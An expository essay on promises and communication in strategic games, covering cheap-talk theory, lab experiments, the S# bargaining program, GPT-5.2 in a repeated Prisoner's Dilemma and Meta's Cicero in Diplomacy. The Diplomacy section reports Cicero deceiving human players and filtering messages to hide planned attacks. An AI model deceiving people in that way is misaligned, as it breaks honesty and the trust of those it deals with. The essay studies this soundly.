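In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs from an experiment described below, with Anna's points first:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Anna defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

Suppose Anna and Bob play once and Anna says, "I'll cooperate." If Bob believes her and cooperates, she gets 30 points for keeping her word and 37 for breaking it. If he defects, she gets nothing for keeping her word and 17 for breaking it. She also wants Bob to cooperate whatever she plans to do, so she would make the same promise if she intended to defect, and Bob learns nothing from it.

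In the Stag Hunt described earlier, an announcement of "stag" is believable for two reasons. If the partner believes the announcement, the speaker does best by hunting stag. A speaker who plans to hunt hare gets 0 whatever the partner does, and so has nothing to gain by lying. Farrell and Rabin call a promise with the first property self-committing. A promise is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

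A small change to the Stag Hunt shows that a player can have reason to follow through on an announcement even when it doesn't reveal their plans. Suppose a hare hunter gets half a point when the other player hunts stag. A player whose partner believes an announcement of "stag" should still hunt stag, since that earns 1 point instead of 0.5. But a player who has already decided to hunt hare now also wants the partner to hunt stag, so the announcement no longer reveals which animal the speaker plans to hunt.

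Repetition can make a promise believable even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose that after every round there is an 80 per cent chance of another, and that Bob will cooperate until Anna defects and then defect for good. The game lasts five rounds on average. If Anna always cooperates, she scores 30 points a round, or 150 on average. If she always defects, she scores 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later round, or 105 on average, so she has a reason to keep a promise to cooperate.

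However, two players who both expect defection will still defect, so they need a way to reach the better outcome. Suppose Anna has to choose between Bob's strategy and always defecting, and thinks Bob might do either. Cooperation is her better choice if she thinks he is at least 27 per cent likely to cooperate. A short conversation may be enough to persuade her of that.

### How much a sender can reveal

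A sender whose interests partly differ from the receiver's may be able to tell the truth, but only vaguely. Suppose a treasure is equally likely to be anywhere along a 100-metre corridor, and Anna knows where it is. Bob wants to stop as close to it as he can, but Anna wants him to stop 10 metres beyond it, where she gets a private bonus.

If Bob trusted exact positions, Anna would add 10 metres to each one. Bob would expect this and subtract 10, so Anna would add more, and eventually Bob would learn nothing from exact reports. But Anna can truthfully tell him whether the treasure is in the first 30 metres or the last 70. Bob then walks to the middle of that stretch, at 15 or 65 metres. If the treasure is exactly 30 metres along, Anna wants him at 40, halfway between those two points. If it is nearer, she prefers him at 15, and if it is further, she prefers him at 65, so in both cases she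 does best by telling the truth.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show that under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium effectively reports only which interval the private fact lies in. They also show that, in a certain sense, messages are more informative when the players' preferences are more similar. In the corridor, there could be three intervals instead of two if Anna wanted Bob only 5 metres past the treasure. If she wanted him 25 metres or more past it, she couldn't tell him anything useful. Replacing a few fixed signals with free text wouldn't help, because the limit comes from their differing interests, not from the channel.

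*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which players can withhold information but can't lie about it. For example, if Anna could show Bob a photograph of the treasure's position, he wouldn't need to trust her, and if she refused, he might reasonably wonder why.

### One speaker or two

In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) tested what people do when telling the truth may reduce their payoff. Two players each choose X or Y and get nothing if their choices differ. If both choose X, player 1 gets 1 point, and if both choose Y, player 2 gets 1 point. The other player gets a consolation prize of 0.65 or 0.90 points. Each player knows only the size of their own consolation prize, which is 0.65 in 60 per cent of cases.

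The total is highest when the player with the larger prize gives way, because that player loses only 0.10 points by doing so. The researchers assigned 144 students to three conditions, in which both players, one player or neither could announce the size of their prize before choosing. The announcements were fixed signals, "0.65" or "0.90", and players could lie. Everyone played 20 rounds in groups of eight, with changing partners.

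If listeners always responded as they should, a single speaker with a 0.90 prize would gain 0.10 by claiming to have the smaller prize. Standard theory therefore predicts that one-way announcements won't be both truthful and useful. But single speakers told the truth 81 per cent of the time, and when both players made announcements, they told the truth 78 per cent of the time.

| Who could make an announcement | Pairs that made the same choice |
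|---|---|
| One player | 69% |
| Both players | 63% |
| Neither | 52% |

One honest announcement gives a pair all the information it needs. If the speaker has the larger prize and gives way, the pair gets 1.90 points, the most possible. If the speaker has the smaller prize and the listener gives way, the pair gets the most that any agreement could give them, whatever the listener's prize. A second announcement can't raise this total, but it can create a tie, where both players announce the same prize. Among pairs in which both players told the truth, 48 per cent failed to match when their prizes were equal, because their messages gave them no basis for deciding who should give way, compared with 20 per cent when their prizes differed.

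The evidence that one speaker is better than two is modest. The difference in payoffs was significant at the 5 per cent level in the second half of the experiment (p = 0.037) but not over the whole experiment (p = 0.078).

Cabrales and colleagues suggest that people may dislike lying. Another possible reason for honesty is that it earned slightly more points, whether or not the speakers realised it. Listeners gave way 72 per cent of the time when the speaker claimed the smaller prize, but took their own favourite outcome 88 per cent of the time when the speaker claimed the larger one. A speaker with a 0.90 prize could therefore expect 0.72 points from lying and insisting on their favourite, compared with 0.79 from telling the truth and giving way.

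### A program that bargains in stock phrases

*Cooperating with Machines* describes S#, a program that Jacob Crandall and colleagues built to make proposals, promises and threats. S# extends an earlier program, S++, which can't send or interpret messages. S++ did best in a comparison of 25 programs playing one another, but in a first study with people, pairs of one person and S++ cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People didn't cooperate consistently with each other either.

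Before a game starts, S# calculates a set of strategies, which the researchers call experts. Some propose a deal and keep to it whatever happens. Others, called trigger strategies, also punish a partner who breaks the deal. The deals range from an equal split to ones that favour one player. The set also includes a simple learning program and a cautious strategy that protects against the worst case.

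S# estimates the most it could earn with each expert and compares this with its aspiration level, the payoff per round it believes it can achieve. If the partner has proposed a plan, S# looks for experts that fit the proposal and are good enough:

$$E(t) = \{e_j \in E_{\text{cong}}(t) : \rho_j(t) \geq \alpha(t)\}$$

$E_{\text{cong}}(t)$ is the set of experts that fit the partner's proposal in round $t$, $\rho_j(t)$ is the potential payoff of expert $e_j$, and $\alpha(t)$ is the aspiration level. If no expert passes both tests, S# ignores the proposal and considers every expert that is good enough. It follows the chosen expert for $m$ rounds, earning an average of $R$ points, and then updates its aspiration:

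$$\alpha(t+m) = \lambda^m \alpha(t) + (1-\lambda^m) R$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the aspiration changes. For example, if $\lambda^m$ is 0.9 and S# earns only 1 point a round, an aspiration of 3 falls to 2.8. Poor results therefore lead S# to consider deals it would have rejected before.

S# speaks by choosing from 19 stock phrases. Each expert has a small state machine, like the automata in the silent maze game but with phrases as its output. With a trigger strategy, it works roughly like this:

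| What has happened | What S# tells its partner |
|---|---|
| The strategy begins | It proposes a deal and threatens to punish the partner for breaking it |
| The partner keeps to the deal | Praise |
| The partner breaks the deal | A complaint |
| The partner has gained by breaking the deal | It will punish the partner |
| The punishment is under way | It is pleased to be reducing the partner's payoff |
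| The punishment is over | It forgives the partner |

S# threatens that if its partner defects, it will defect in return until the partner has fewer points than cooperation would have brought. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, a partner who defects against a cooperating S# gets 5 points instead of 3. After one round of punishment the partner has 6 points, the same as two rounds of cooperation would have brought. After two rounds of punishment the partner has 7 points instead of 9, so S# stops.

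S# usually does what it announces because the same expert produces its phrases and chooses its moves. In the kitchen agent, by contrast, separate parts of the system produced the messages and the actions.

In the final study, 66 people played three repeated games without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma; Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down but both do badly if neither does; and the Alternator Game, in which players do best by taking turns. When messages were allowed, people chose from the same list as S#, and each player sent their messages before seeing the other's.

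Across the three games, talk doubled the proportion of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether two people played each other or a person played S#. S# used significantly more threats and hostile phrases, while people used more praise. Even so, S# and human partners did not differ significantly in how intelligent players thought they were, how clear their intentions seemed, or how often players took them for humans.

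Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without messages as human pairs did with messages. When the copies could also exchange messages, they cooperated more consistently than the human pairs. Crandall and colleagues attribute the gap to two human habits. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable share broke promises. Crandall told Neuroscience News that about half of the human players lied at some point.

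The researchers then estimated how well human pairs would have done if people had kept their promises and had not abandoned cooperation. They concluded that these pairs could have done nearly as well as pairs of S#. The estimate assumes that everyone would otherwise have played the same way, but a player who noticed that their partner never retaliated might have taken advantage of it.

Plans are harder for S# to express in games where they involve many moves. In the Block Game, players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. They can each collect a fair but mediocre set worth 18 points, or one can get 40 and the other 10. If they alternate who gets 40, each averages 25. S# uses phrases such as "I get the higher payoff" instead of listing the blocks it wants, so the partner has to work out the details. An early version of S# could send messages but not respond to them, yet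 talking still raised its payoffs substantially when it played with people.

### A language model in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos used free text instead of stock phrases. They had 234 people play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with the payoffs in the first table. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Most people were in three groups that played with GPT-5.2, which they knew was an AI and which had no memory of previous games. A fourth group played with other people.

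| Partner and channel | People | Participant cooperated | Both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 72 | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | 69% |

One conversation before the first round raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. In an earlier experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler with similar payoffs, human pairs cooperated about 11 points more when they could talk before every round rather than only before the first. Those players received wrong information about their partner's choice 10 per cent of the time, so they may have had more misunderstandings to clear up.

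Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one exchange was enough because the AI was predictable. It cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games, with or without chat, and rarely defected first, so there was little lost cooperation for a second conversation to restore.

Without chat, the AI's friendly opening was often not enough to sustain cooperation, which broke down in 64 per cent of games. The human defected first in nearly all of those games. Constant defection best described the strategy of 40 per cent of people who played without chat, but only 2 to 6 per cent of people after chat.

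People cooperated about 8 points more with the talking AI than with a talking human, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.051). In the last three games the gap was only 3 points. The study does not establish that people cooperated more with a talking machine, and it gives no sign that they cooperated less. The human pairs also had shorter chats, 40 seconds instead of two minutes, and played at a different university from the people who chatted with the AI. The group without chat played at that second university too, so location could have contributed to the 35-point gap attributed to talking, though it is unlikely to explain all of it.

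There was no human group without chat, so we don't know whether talk helps more with an AI than with a person. Other research has found a "machine penalty", meaning that people cooperate less with machines than with people. The title of a 2026 study, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly but not when acting selfishly or altruistically*, suggests that the agent's conduct also matters. People may exploit an agent that always gives way.

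Anwar and Georgalos also conclude that participants nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only half their threats. However, these figures combine messages from people and the AI. When chat was available before every round, 33 per cent of all messages contained a threat, compared with only 1.6 per cent of those written by people. People wrote about 14 of the roughly 560 threats and about 10 of the roughly 520 offers to cooperate if the partner did. The figures on promises and threats therefore mostly describe GPT-5.2, which kept its conditional promises and was often more lenient than it had threatened to be.

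Before the first round, 39 per cent of people's written contributions contained a promise to cooperate, while only 21 per cent stated any rule for the whole game. When two people talked before every round, the median contribution was two words long and no one threatened punishment, but they still cooperated in most rounds.

### Diplomacy with and without messages

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can do well for as long as the game lasts, but most alliances in Diplomacy eventually stop being useful to one of their members. Diplomacy players write their orders in secret and are free to break their promises.

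Many attacks in Diplomacy need an ally's support. If an English army in Holland attacks a French army in Belgium alone, the forces are equal and the attack fails. With support from a German army in the Ruhr, it succeeds, two against one. To get that support, England has to tell Germany exactly which move it plans to make. Germany can then betray England by telling France, which can stop the attack by supporting its army in Belgium with a second army in Burgundy.

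In 2022, a team at Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays with typed messages, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning*. Cicero first predicts what each player will do, using the position on the board, the conversation and a model trained on human games. It then searches for good orders that don't depart too far from human habits, since a plan is useless if it requires people to act in ways they wouldn't. In simplified form, it chooses orders $a$ with probability

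$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a) \exp\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\tau(a)$ is the probability that a human would choose those orders, $Q(a)$ is their expected value, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps Cicero closer to human play. Suppose people choose one option 80 per cent of the time and another 20 per cent, but the second has a value of 0.5 and the first 0.3. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, Cicero would choose the second about 65 per cent of the time.

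Cicero bases each message on the orders it plans to give and the orders it aims to get from the recipient. The Meta team calls both sets of orders "intents". A language model writes candidate messages to fit these intents, and other programs remove those that make no sense or contradict the plan.

A further check estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour and removes messages that would hurt Cicero's prospects. Without it, a message based on Cicero's true plan could warn a player that Cicero is about to attack them. The check lets Cicero avoid mentioning the attack without necessarily saying anything false. But Cicero also plans again as new messages arrive, so it may announce a move it plans to make and then make a different one.

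Cicero played 40 anonymous online games with 82 people. Its average score was more than twice theirs, and it ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who played more than one game. These results don't show how much the messages helped, because no silent version of Cicero played in the same league.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between people and Cicero and analysed the messages alongside the moves. Cicero consistently outplayed people, but the researchers attributed this to its strategy. They found that its communication was still limited and that it struggled to persuade or deceive.

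In their 2024 paper *AI Deception*, Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues object to Meta's description of Cicero as largely honest. They describe a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England it would defend England against anyone who did so. The two papers are compatible, since a program can sometimes deceive people without being good at deception or winning because of it.

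Later projects have separated the two skills again. *DipLLM*, from 2025, is a language model trained to play Diplomacy without messages. Its developers report that it outperformed Cicero in this version of the game with about 1.5 per cent as much training data. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, which Alexander Duffy, Samuel Paech and colleagues published the same year, lets ordinary language models negotiate and play without special training, which makes it easier to compare how they persuade or betray each other. Larger models generally did best, but games between AI agents can't show whether people would trust them.

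### When private information is dangerous to share

A player in Gnomes at Night can describe every wall without risk, because the partner can use the information only to help. In Diplomacy, a player who says "I can't defend Belgium" also reveals a constraint, but the listener may respond by attacking Belgium.

Whether to share such a fact depends on how likely the listener is to misuse it. If a loyal listener would bring the speaker a gain of $g$, a disloyal one would cause a loss of $l$, and the listener is loyal with probability $p$, sharing pays when

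$$pg > (1-p)l \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

If England would gain one territory with Germany's help but lose two if Germany betrayed it, England should reveal its plan only if it thinks the chance that Germany will help is greater than two-thirds.

Some plans are safer to reveal than to hide, but honestly revealing others invites exploitation. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner who hears "I'll cooperate until you defect, and then I'll defect for good" has a reason to cooperate, because they can expect 150 points from cooperating and 105 from defecting. A partner who hears and believes "I'll cooperate whatever you do" can expect 185 points from defecting every time.

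Listening also carries a risk, because a partner could keep proposing cooperation to S# and defect each time S# agreed. S# therefore listens less often to a partner who doesn't follow through on their own proposals. It also stops talking when a partner repeatedly ignores its proposals, partly to avoid revealing its plans and partly because people use silence as a punishment.

Such precautions may matter more for machines than for people. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* cites earlier findings that people are more likely to lie and cheat when they believe their partner is a machine. S# played with its identity hidden, so its results don't show how people would have treated its promises if they had known it was a machine. GPT-5.2's partners did know, and most cooperated after a single conversation, but GPT-5.2 also punished people who defected. An agent that revealed its plans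 just as openly but never retaliated would be much easier to exploit.
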